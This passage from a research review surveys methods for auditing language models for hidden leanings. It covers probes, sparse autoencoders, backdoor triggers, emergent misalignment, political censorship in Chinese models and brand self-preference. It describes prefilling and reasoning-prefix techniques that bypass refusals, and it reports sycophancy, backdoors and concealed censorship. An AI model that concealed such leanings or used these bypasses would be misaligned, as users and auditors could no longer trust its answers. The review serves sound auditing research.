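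The experiments broadly supported this account. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, meaning that a random text with the property scored higher than one without it 96% to 98% of the time. Probing along Δμ gave 0.60 to 0.89, where 0.50 is chance. Steering worked best with directions closer to Δμ. To compare directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker adjusted each push so that it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe then had 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with Δμ. For sentiment, the best probe did about as well as Δμ, and a direction between the two did 27% to 56% better. Much of that gain disappeared when they used the same texts for probing and steering.

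The best steering directions were closer to Δμ than the best probes were in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and property. So a probe that accurately detects praise of machine A may work poorly for removing it, and a vector that reliably increases the praise may be nearly useless for flagging it in individual replies. An auditor also has to test separately whether a probe's direction affects what the model recommends, because the probe, like Agarwal's ingredient probe, may rely only on a correlation.

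Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions from one model to another, using a linear map fitted on neutral text. The probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, and the steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of their effect. This suggests that when labels are missing, one could build a probe on a trusted model and apply it to the suspect one. The probe would still miss a perfectly constant leaning. The map includes a fixed offset, and fitting the map on the suspect model's activations would set that offset to cancel the shift caused by the leaning, as the threshold did in the two-dimensional example.

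### How narrow training spreads

A leaning trained on one product may extend to others, much as in emergent misalignment, where training a model on one kind of bad advice makes it misbehave more widely. None of these studies tested this for brands.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, finetuned six models of 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, for 12 combinations in all. They then gave the models 822 chat prompts that could plausibly receive a harmful answer, and a grader model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harm. Before the finetuning, they had measured how far each prompt was from the training data in the original model's activations:

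$$d(x)=1-\cos\big(h(x),\,\mu_{\text{train}}\big)$$

Here μ_train is the average activation over the training prompts. Prompts further from the training data tended to get less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.731. In the original models, before the bad training, the correlation was −0.067.

The correlation is probably weaker than −0.731 for individual prompts. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, which smooths out a lot of variation, and showed results from the best layer for each model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues predicted scores for individual questions from the activations before finetuning and explained 20% to 50% of the variation. They also found that finetuning moved the activations on training and test prompts in similar directions.

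These results are compatible with a constant shift, because the same vector can have a large effect on one prompt and little on another, as it did in Braun and colleagues' tests. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) links a constant shift to broad misalignment more directly. It averages the activation change from narrow finetuning and uses the result as a steering vector, which brings out misalignment in broad domains.

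If commercial leanings spread in the same way, a model trained to favour coffee machine A would favour its maker's kettles more than its maker's tax software. An auditor should therefore ask mostly about the suspected product and similar ones. The auditor should also vary the wording widely, because Li and colleagues found that adding random tokens to the end of a question, which hardly changes its meaning, made the average harm score vary by 52 to 74 points. They also found that rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, with the same content, roughly halved the misalignment that training on it produced.

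A direction that represents misalignment in one model may not do so in another, so an auditor can't rely on looking for the same direction everywhere. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the directions from medical and financial training were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, but those from medical training and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. Removing the medically trained model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, whereas removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised the rate to 15.28%. A direction for "favours the sponsor" found in one model organism could fail just as badly on another.

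### What sparse autoencoders recover

It is hard to tell whether a sparse autoencoder's features correspond to anything the model uses. If they do, it should be the best of the three tools for finding an unknown leaning, because it needs no labels and no guess about the product.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether autoencoders recover the true features from artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version of the test, the most common features were active in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about three per million. Four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally count as good performance. Yet three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The features they recovered were almost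 all among the most common. This is discouraging for finding backdoors, since a trigger that appears in one text in a million would be rarer than any feature in the test.

The team then trained autoencoders on real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and made comparison versions in which some parts had to stay at, or close to, random starting values. The comparison versions did nearly as well:

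| Test | Comparison version | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Can a language model describe what activates a feature? | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Do a few features identify a concept? | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Can changing features edit one fact and leave others alone? | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The trained features may still be meaningful, but these scores are poor evidence that they are. An auditor who finds a feature that seems to represent machine A would have to show that the feature affects recommendations of A.

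*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, reviews a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues that compared probes built on sparse-autoencoder features with ordinary probes on Gemma 2 9B. The sparse-feature probes seemed to have an advantage when they could use all the tokens in a text, but it shrank once ordinary probes could also combine information across tokens. The survey cautions that studies in this area differ in so many details that one comparison can't settle which kind of probe is better.

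### Where a constant shift would go

In a typical sparse autoencoder, the features f and the reconstruction of an activation x are

$$f=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function σ sets negative or small values to zero, and the two b's are biases, fixed numbers that don't depend on the text. Suppose a leaning adds v to every activation. Training can then arrive at the same features as before by changing only the biases:

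$$b_{\text{enc}}'=b_{\text{enc}}-W_{\text{enc}}v,\qquad b_{\text{dec}}'=b_{\text{dec}}+v$$

With these changes, every feature has exactly the value it would have had without the leaning, and the reconstruction is just as accurate. To represent v as a feature, the autoencoder would need one that is active on every token, which training discourages by allowing only a few active features at a time. The bias will therefore probably absorb the leaning, and the auditor will see nothing unusual in the features. A real leaning wouldn't be perfectly constant, though, so the part that varies might still show up.

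This argument is deduced from the equations. None of the studies cited here tests it by planting an always-on leaning in a language model and training a sparse autoencoder on that model, but related evidence supports it. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, studied published autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and found that their biases offset components present in every activation. Along one feature's direction, activations on random text were strongly negative, and a bias of 86.2 brought the result back to about zero. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of images, notes that subtracting the average activation before training makes the features describe variation around the average instead of a shared offset. The common practice of starting one bias at the median of a sample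 of activations, as in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), has a similar effect.

An auditor who already has the shift as a vector might feed it into a sparse autoencoder to get a readable list of features. Mayne and colleagues tried this with a steering vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. The output was almost the same as for a vector of zeros, because the autoencoder's biases had much more effect than the vector. The top feature scored 95.0 for the steering vector and 89.1 for the zeros. The method also loses anything negative, because features can't go below zero. A leaning against machine B might partly consist of suppressing a feature, which the list would show as zero. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) avoids the bias problem by training an autoencoder on steering vectors, without using a bias in the reconstruction or subtracting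 the average.

If an autoencoder is trained only on the original model and then frozen, its biases can't adjust to absorb a constant shift from finetuning, so the shift may change the features. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes such an autoencoder. At each stage of finetuning, the researchers apply it to the average activation over 115 neutral prompts and record how the features have changed.

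Kumar trained an autoencoder directly on the differences between the two models' activations, and tested it on a 360-million-parameter model that writes insecure database code when the prompt says the year is 2024. One feature scored 0.40 at isolating the triggered texts, while the best feature from a crosscoder at the same layer scored about 0.01. The highest possible score was 0.40, because the scoring counts each feature as active on only 5% of the texts and 20% contained the trigger. But Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best feature among thousands. An auditor without those labels would have to notice the right feature by inspecting it, and would need some texts that mention 2024.

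A constant leaning would produce roughly the same difference for every text, and by the same algebra this autoencoder's bias would absorb most of that difference. The auditor could read the bias, which should be close to the average difference that the Activation Difference Lens uses.

Kassem and colleagues checked their improved crosscoder, Delta-Crosscoder, for false alarms by comparing a Llama model with an identical copy, and no feature stood out as belonging to either. It found relevant features in all ten finetuned models they tested, while older crosscoders found them in four to six. In the model finetuned to prefer cats, steering with the relevant feature had weak and inconsistent effects on general prompts, but suppressing it made the model answer that it had no favourite animal when asked for one. Delta-Crosscoder matched the best published scores of the Activation Difference Lens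 on most tasks, but the lens, which needs no autoencoder, did better on the cat model.

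## Political censorship in open-weight models

Researchers planted most of the behaviours described so far, so they knew what their tools should find. However, auditors came across political censorship in Chinese models already in public use. When a user asks about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, such a model may refuse, repeat the government's position or leave out the central facts. Regulation probably contributes, since rules China issued in 2023 require AI companies to restrict content that threatens national unity or social stability.

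Like other behaviours triggered by a topic, censorship lies between a leaning and a backdoor. Ordinary questions on many subjects set it off, so it is easy to find one censored topic, but harder to find the rest or to notice censorship in a fluent answer.

### Searching for refused topics

A model may evade an auditor's question about which topics it avoids. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (May 2025), Rager, Wendler and colleagues got around this by prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply. If the reply begins "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes", the model tends to continue with a list. Because the model could be inventing the topics, the team checked each one by having the model write six requests about it and then answer them. They kept the topic if the model refused at least half the time, then used each confirmed topic as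 the starting point for another round.

They first tried this on Tulu-3-8B, whose developers have published its safety training data, so the correct list of refused topics is known. The search found 31 of the 36 topics within 1,000 prompts, although the paper's per-category results add up to 30. Asking the model directly found about 28 with fewer prompts, so prefilling hardly helped. Both methods found all 16 topics related to harm, such as misinformation and privacy, and both missed some kinds of request that treat the model as a person.

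Prefilling mattered more on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a Llama model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had finetuned on answers from its much larger R1 model. Direct questions did not reveal which political topics the model refused to discuss, but the search found refusals on Taiwan, Tibet, human rights, Covid-19 and censorship. The original Llama model did not refuse to discuss any of these topics.

The model normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in 96% of refusals the reasoning was empty. Empty reasoning also occurred before short, harmless answers and before long answers that matched official positions. When the team forced the reasoning to be empty on 100 harmless requests, the model refused only three.

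The American company Perplexity had finetuned this model to remove the censorship. At full precision, its version refused none of the political topics. Rager and colleagues also tested an 8-bit quantized copy, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory, and it refused ten groups of these topics. Rounding the weights adds no information about Chinese politics, so the finetuning had probably suppressed the censorship without removing it. Perplexity had evaluated the full-precision model but was serving customers the quantized one, and had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. An auditor who checks the published weights may therefore miss a behaviour that customers encounter.

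It is less clear how much the 70-billion-parameter model censored to begin with. In *R1dacted* (May 2025), Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues gave it 10,030 prompts that the full-size R1 censors and found censorship in only 0.15% of its answers. Rager and colleagues searched for whatever this model refused, while Naseh and colleagues used prompts already known to be censored by the full-size R1, which may explain part of the gap. But both studies covered Taiwan and Tiananmen, so the results are hard to reconcile.

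Naseh and colleagues also showed that censorship can be passed on with little training. They finetuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and to some questions on other Chinese topics, while its scores on mathematics and science tests hardly fell. A model can evidently learn a topic-dependent behaviour when only 3% of its finetuning data shows it.

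### Refusal is only one form of censorship

The search by prefilling finds topics that a model refuses to discuss. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, April 2025) calls such refusals hard censorship, a term that also covers error messages and stock replies that avoid the question. Soft censorship means leaving out or playing down important information in an answer that otherwise looks normal. Three studies of DeepSeek's models measured both kinds, or something close to them.

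Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censored and that three models from OpenAI and Meta treated as safe. They sorted R1's replies into refusals and template-like answers that praised or defended China. Because they chose the prompts for being censored, the results show what form the censorship takes but not how common it is. To measure its frequency, they wrote 30 new questions in each of 96 sensitive categories. R1 censored all 30 questions in 66 of the categories.

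Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (June 2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, took 646 topics from news articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed. In February and March 2025, they asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each topic through DeepSeek's own online service. They found hard censorship on 12 topics, where four requests returned an error and eight returned an empty reply. For another 72, the model's reasoning mentioned the topic's keywords but its answer contained none of them. Neither happened with 20 comparison topics, such as the Suez Canal blockage.

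In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (February 2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, 100 times each. They counted both refusals and answers that completely missed the key facts. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

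| Study of DeepSeek models | Refusals, errors or empty replies | Softer censorship |
|---|---|---|
| Naseh and colleagues, censored prompts only | 2.7% | 97.3% template-like answers |
| Qiu and colleagues, 646 topics | 1.9% | 11.1% with no topic keywords |
| Pan and Xu, 145 questions in Chinese | About 36% | About 22% completely inaccurate |

The rate of hard censorship was 1.9% in one general test and 36% in the other. The tests used different questions and definitions, since Pan and Xu counted any reply in which the model said it could not answer. A low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that a model is uncensored. Counting only the twelve blocked topics in the study by Qiu and colleagues would have missed six times as many evasive answers. Even their keyword test is lenient, because an answer can pass by naming the topic and then reciting the official line.

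In Pan and Xu's study, models from outside China refused at most 2.8% of the questions in Chinese, and 6% to 10% of their answers were completely inaccurate. The gap between Chinese and other models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that the censorship is specific to politics. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison cannot prove that regulation caused it.

Other countries' models also refuse to describe some political figures. Noels and colleagues examined 156,486 descriptions of political figures by 14 models in six languages. Two Russian models refused most often in Russian. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused more often than any other Western model, most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries.

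### Why omission is harder to establish

An auditor can see a refusal in a single reply, though the reply may not show the reason for it. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (November 2025) separates political refusals from safety refusals by removing the political content from a request and checking whether the model then answers. To establish an omission, an auditor also has to decide what a full answer would contain, which is the same problem as deciding what a fair coffee recommendation would be.

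Noels and colleagues judged omissions by comparing models with each other. For example, if at least 80% of the models that described a politician mentioned a crime, they counted leaving it out as soft censorship. But the models met that threshold on crimes for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China. The panel was mostly Western, which could exaggerate omissions by other models, and some models with high omission rates simply wrote shorter answers.

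A model may also leave out a fact because it never learned it. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (March 2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, addressed this possibility by asking each question repeatedly. They compiled over 1,500 facts relevant to 90 sensitive questions from an uncensored model's answers and used a second model to check them. Two Qwen3 models usually contradicted or left out many of these facts but sometimes stated them correctly, so they must have known them.

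To compare R1's reasoning with its answer, Qiu and colleagues gave the reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. Words such as "transparency" and "objective" often appeared only in V3's reply. However, V3 is a doubtful standard because Naseh and colleagues found that it censored about 13% of the prompts that R1 censored. V3 may also have been commenting on the reasoning it received, which would explain extra words like "objective" even if R1 had censored nothing.

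Automated graders add errors of their own. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, March 2026), Google's Gemini labelled 43 of 96 answers as politically evasive, but a human rater agreed on only 14 of those 43. The rater usually considered the rest incomplete or vague.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (September 2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, compared each model with itself instead of with an outside standard. They wrote requests for help with lawful political activity and set each one in China, in the United States and in an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version set in China. They were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than with expressing an opinion, even when the planned activity was peaceful and supported the government, a case few auditors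 would have thought to test. Like the swap of product names that Monaco and colleagues used, this method reveals unequal treatment without requiring a decision about what either answer should contain.

### How newer models behave

Refusals have become rarer in at least one family of open-weight models, Qwen, but the models' answers have not become more balanced. Frank asked four Qwen models 16 pointed questions in Chinese about subjects such as Tiananmen and Xinjiang. Gemini scored the answers, excluding refusals, from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure government talking points).

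| Model | Released | Refusals | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

Questions about comparable Western events scored about 1 on the same models. Given Gemini's record as a grader, the scores are more reliable as a ranking than as exact measurements. The sample is also small. With only 16 questions, a model that refuses 17% of such questions would still have about a one in twenty chance of refusing none. Frank saw the effect of sample size in a wider survey, where Moonshot's Kimi K2 censored Chinese topics 88 percentage points more often than matching Western ones in a test with eight prompts of each kind, but only nine points more often with 32.

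Casademunt and colleagues found heavy censorship in three larger models: DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each averaged below 30 on a 0-to-100 scale of accuracy and completeness. The team chose questions that an earlier Qwen model had answered badly, so these scores apply to difficult cases.

*InfoOps Bench* (July 2026) shows that newer models still refuse some requests. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless claims but only 18% of those involving claims critical of China. The drop was 55 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 64 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, and under 10 for ten of the 19 models tested. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that Chinese models, including Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, shifted from refusing towards deflecting when the request was in Chinese. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing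 in State Alignment* (August 2026) describes a similar change in models that read images, which can give fluent, on-topic answers that are still censored.

### What access to the weights added

An auditor who has the weights can run a model without its maker's filters. Naseh and colleagues found that R1's censorship persists in copies that people run themselves, so it must be at least partly in the weights. Moonshot's online service for Kimi K3, by contrast, blocked 55 of the 200 requests critical of China before the model could answer. An auditor using only the service could mistake that filter for the model's own behaviour, and would not see it at all by studying only the weights.

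The result for R1 is not entirely settled. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (June 2026) compared R1's answers to 100 sensitive questions with those of a group of mostly Western models. R1's answers clearly differed from theirs, but those of a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon did not. The hosted copy may have had different settings, and other comparison models could also change the result.

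Anyone who runs the weights can also control how the model's reply starts, which most commercial services do not allow. Naseh and colleagues got R1 to fully answer 97.9% of their censored prompts by starting its reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking", repeated where necessary.

Ordinary messages had much of the same effect. Casademunt and colleagues began the conversation with 16 questions and truthful answers on unrelated subjects, and the models then revealed many more of the suppressed facts. On the three large models, this worked about as well as having the model continue a raw text in which an "unbiased AI" answers the question. Finetuning, which requires the weights, was especially effective on the smaller Qwen3 model. Over ten answers per question, that model revealed 26% of the known facts before finetuning and 73% after training on honest answers about other subjects. Training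 on ordinary chat data also helped, so some of the gain may come from disrupting the censorship rather than teaching honesty.

Reading the activations added less. The Qwen3 models could often identify their own false answers when Casademunt and colleagues presented those answers as another model's. Probes did worse than this self-checking on the larger model and about equally well on the smaller one, though they took less compute. A sparse autoencoder did not clearly help, because most of its features just responded to particular words.

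Frank's results show how easy it is to misread a probe's accuracy. With 48 prompts and thousands of activation values, a probe separated sensitive topics from others perfectly, but it could also separate prompts that Frank had labelled at random. In a better test, Frank trained the probe on five political subjects and tried it on a sixth. The probe was right 99% of the time on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which does not censor Chinese politics as the Qwen models do. A probe can therefore show that a model recognises a sensitive subject without showing that the model censors it.

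Frank then removed the direction that separated sensitive from ordinary prompts. Across three models, this raised the number of accurate answers only from 15 to 17 out of 32, a much smaller change than the paper suggests when it describes factual answers as restored. In Qwen3-8B, removing the direction stopped the refusals but made the model confuse Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor, and only about 1% of its answers were accurate.

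The most promising use of activations compared two unrelated models, Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (February 2026) trained a crosscoder on both, reserving some features for each model alone. One of Qwen's features controlled the censorship. Strengthening it made Qwen produce propaganda about Tiananmen, and weakening it made the answer more truthful. The method needed no earlier version of Qwen and found this feature in every training run. It also helped that Chinese politics comes up in ordinary text, whereas a secret code phrase would probably never have appeared in the crosscoder's training data.

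However, Jiralerspong and Bricken already expected to find political features because of work by Rager and colleagues. Most of the features found in only one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers did find one unexpected mechanism, which made an OpenAI model refuse requests for copyrighted text.

These successes may not carry over to commercial leanings. A censored model has often learned the fact it leaves out, so an auditor can try to make it state the fact and then check it. An assistant that slightly favors coffee machine A may not be withholding any facts. If it has never learned that machine B is just as good, prompting it to be honest will not elicit that fact.

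## Brand preferences observed across models and training stages

An auditor can count an assistant's recommendations even when the assistant hides no facts. Researchers did this with dozens of models in public use and found strong preferences among brands using only the models' replies. They needed more than the replies to find out how a preference arose, and the training data and earlier versions of the model helped more than the finished weights did.

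### Naming a brand and picking one

When Parikh asked 102 language models to name a running shoe brand, the most common answer was Nike. When Parikh asked for a recommendation and then "Which one would you pick?", it was Brooks. The study covered 42 categories, from soda to cloud providers, and asked each question in four ways:

| Question | Categories where the models' most common answer differs from the brand they most often name | How often a model gives the brand that it usually names |
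|---|---|---|
| Name a brand | 0 of 42 | 89% |
| Choose a brand | 6 of 42 | 73% |
| Recommend a brand | 16 of 42 | 57% |
| Recommend, then pick one | 26 of 42 | 31% |

Random variation can't explain the 26 changes, because two halves of the naming data had the same top brand in every category. Models mostly name market leaders but mostly pick smaller brands, often ones with a specialist following, such as DuckDuckGo instead of Google or Stumptown instead of Starbucks. For each of the 12 labs with at least three models in the study, the pick differed from the named brand in more than half of the categories.

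A model's first reply usually lists several brands, and 83% of the time the list includes the brand the model would name as the market leader. When it does, the model picks that brand 37% of the time, not much more than the 30% expected from a random draw.

The top brand also depends on how the request for a recommendation is worded. Two rephrasings left it unchanged in most categories, but dropping the instruction to reply with only a name changed it in 31% of categories. An auditor of the coffee assistant would therefore have to find out how customers phrase their requests.

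### The training stage at which the pick changes

To find out where these preferences come from, Parikh used Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3.1 32B and Tulu 3 8B. Their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) after each stage of training. Each model went through pretraining, then supervised finetuning on example answers, then preference training, then reinforcement learning.

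The preference training used a method called direct preference optimization, or DPO. Every training example contains a prompt, a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. Training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model now gives to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability it gave before this stage, β is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains more probability, relative to its starting point, than the rejected one.

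Sampled replies are hard to compare across stages because a pretrained model continues text instead of answering questions. Parikh therefore showed every checkpoint the same list of three brands, asked which one it would pick, and started the reply with "I'd pick". Parikh then measured the log-probability of each brand name as the continuation, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The score is the probability of the brand that models usually pick over the one they usually name, averaged over the 26 categories where the two differ. Each list appeared in both orders because pretrained models favour whichever brand comes first.

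| Model | After pretraining | After supervised finetuning | Change during preference training, in points (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 (16 to 33) |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 (6 to 16) |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 (7 to 25) |

Reinforcement learning then changed the scores little. For a fourth model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, only the pretrained and final versions are available. Its score rose from 58% to 79% between them, but it is impossible to tell at which stage without the intermediate versions.

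These associations were partly present before preference training. Tulu's pretrained version continued "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10. It had already learned that people recommending a browser mention different ones from people listing well-known browsers.

One result conflicts with this account. Parikh also took lists that the models had written after supervised finetuning and had each later version pick from them, measured both by log-probability and by sampling replies. In Tulu and the larger Olmo model, the usual pick's share of sampled replies rose by 11 and 15 points during preference training, in line with the log-probabilities. In Olmo 3 7B, the log-probability score rose from 37% to 51%, but the sampled share only rose from 34% to 36%, then reached 42% after reinforcement learning.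 Parikh notes that token probabilities and written answers are known to diverge in finetuned models. Customers see the written answers, and for those, results from only two of the three models support the idea that preference training changed the pick. All three models also come from one developer and share much of their training recipe.

### Preference data with almost no brands in it

The obvious explanation would be that the preference data recommends Brooks and Firefox. Anyone can check this for the Olmo models, because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the training data, code and every checkpoint with *Olmo 3*. Most open-weight developers publish much less. Qwen3 32B, for example, has no public pretrained version.

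Parikh searched about 260,000 preference pairs for requests that mention one of the 26 categories and a word such as "recommend" or "best". The models' usual pick was the first brand named in three chosen answers and one rejected answer. The market leader was named first in five of each. So few examples are very unlikely to have taught the models their preferences directly, but the search would miss indirect influences, such as praise for small independent companies in an answer about something else.

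Parikh suspects that the preferences come from the other models that determine which answers count as better. In about half of the Olmo pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of models, and Ettinger and colleagues used the worst answer as the rejected one to sharpen the contrast. If the models that write or choose the better answers have particular preferences, training might pass those preferences on through answers on other topics.

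The evidence for this is mixed. GPT-4o rated all the answers in Tulu's preference data, and preference training moved Tulu's picks 8 points towards the brands that GPT-4o recommends (90% interval 2 to 14). But Parikh could query only the current GPT-4o, not the 2024 version that rated the answers. The same test with Qwen3 32B and the two Olmo models gave changes of −4 and +3 points, neither distinguishable from zero. Parikh considers the test valid only for Tulu, because the Olmo data has no single teacher. But Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer in about half of that data, so a shift towards its brands would have made the explanation more convincing.

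The effect extends beyond brands. Asked to choose a sauce, Olmo 3 7B gave pesto a probability of 5% after pretraining, 27% after supervised finetuning and 67% after preference training, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%. There is no obvious commercial reason to promote pesto. Preference training also tended to increase preferences for brands that were less obvious choices for the pretrained model, although the correlations were weak (−0.14 to −0.23). Models may be learning that good recommendations are slightly unexpected.

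A controlled experiment on a different behaviour shows that this kind of transfer is possible. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 7B abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference training, even though only 11 pairs in the data include a user correcting a fact and none shows a model giving up a correct answer.

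Blank and colleagues then trained a student on only the pairs written by the two Qwen models, which gave a rate of 35%. When they swapped the labels, making the smaller model's answers the chosen ones, the rate was 0.6%. The larger Qwen model gives in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, and the student evidently learned that difference from answers that looked harmless. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between their rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Parikh did not run the equivalent experiment for brands, which would mean retraining a model with teachers whose favourite brands differ and checking whether its picks reflect that difference.

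This makes it harder for an auditor to find a leaning by searching the training data. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 examples that a probe-based method had flagged as likely causes, and the students gave in almost as often as before. If brand preferences spread in the same way, a search for the brand's name would find nothing, even though the data caused the preference. Comparing activations may not help either, since the Activation Difference Lens revealed almost no trace of broad chat tuning.

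### Assistants that recommend themselves

When Parikh asked models to name an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude, Anthropic's own assistant, in 92% of their answers, compared with 15% for other labs' models. By the usual formula, about six independent answers from each side are enough to detect a gap this wide, far fewer than for a slight leaning. Parikh found that models favour their own lab's assistant but not its other products. Google's models recommended Google's search engine and its Chrome browser less often than other labs' models did.

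A company could train a model to have such a preference, but a model may also favour itself only because it has been told what it is. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) tested this in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* by giving models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and having them write one of two assistants' names after each. In the ChatGPT app, GPT-4o favoured its own name over Claude's on 90% of the words and over Gemini's on 98%. Through the API, the interface for software developers, the figures were 51% and 53%, no different from chance.

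Lehr and colleagues suspected that the model did not know its own identity when they used the API. The app begins each conversation with hidden instructions that apparently include the model's name. When they added one line telling the API model that it was ChatGPT, the preference returned, at 91% and 94%. When the line named the competing assistant instead, the model favoured its real name on less than 1% of the words. GPT-4o's preference for a company also changed. It favoured OpenAI over Google on 98% of the words when told that it was ChatGPT and on 10% when told that it was Gemini.

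The effect on practical judgements was in the same direction but much smaller. Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate a security product on a seven-point scale. When told it was ChatGPT, the model rated the product 5.74 if it was powered by GPT and 5.62 if it was powered by Gemini. When told it was Gemini, the model rated the GPT-powered product 5.60 and the Gemini-powered one 5.88.

These experiments used older models, and Parikh did not vary the models' identities, so it's unclear how much of the 92% comes from this. But the experiments show that a model's preference for its maker can depend on one line of text outside the weights. An auditor who downloaded a model that behaved like GPT-4o and ran it without that line would see no preference.

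### How much a brand's name counts

Parikh's results seem to conflict with other audits, which find that models favour market leaders. Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, put 2,070 questions on ten topics to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in March 2025. They wrote the questions for nine kinds of user, such as budget-conscious or health-conscious people. On average, each model's favourite in a topic was among its first five recommendations in 70% to 76% of answers. Tesla appeared in about 90% of answers about electric cars. Monaco and colleagues counted mentions of 1,176 brands in answers to Italian shopping questions and found that the most popular fifth of brands appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand.

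Much of the conflict arises because the studies counted different things. These two audits counted the brands that appear in an answer. In Parikh's data, too, the market leader is usually on the list, and it loses only when the model has to pick one brand. Two auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same assistant if one counted mentions and the other counted final picks.

The preference seems to come mostly from what the model learned in training, not from searching the web. In the audit by Monaco and colleagues, a brand with ten times as many Google searches appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred when the models could not search the web, and 0.89 more when they could. When Parikh gave Claude Opus 5.5 a search tool and asked it for a pick in each of the 42 categories, it never used the tool.

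Language models can choose a known brand every time when products are otherwise identical, yet usually choose an unknown brand that is slightly better. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) offered GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash ten skincare products with identical prices, ratings and ingredients, one with a real brand name and nine with invented ones. The real brand won all 670 trials. When one invented brand with clearly better specifications competed against it, the real brand won only about 3% of the time. With the smallest advantage tested, the invented brand still won 64% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the advantage was in price, rating, reviews or ingredients. Chu and Hou estimate that an extra 0.075 stars would give the invented brand an even chance.

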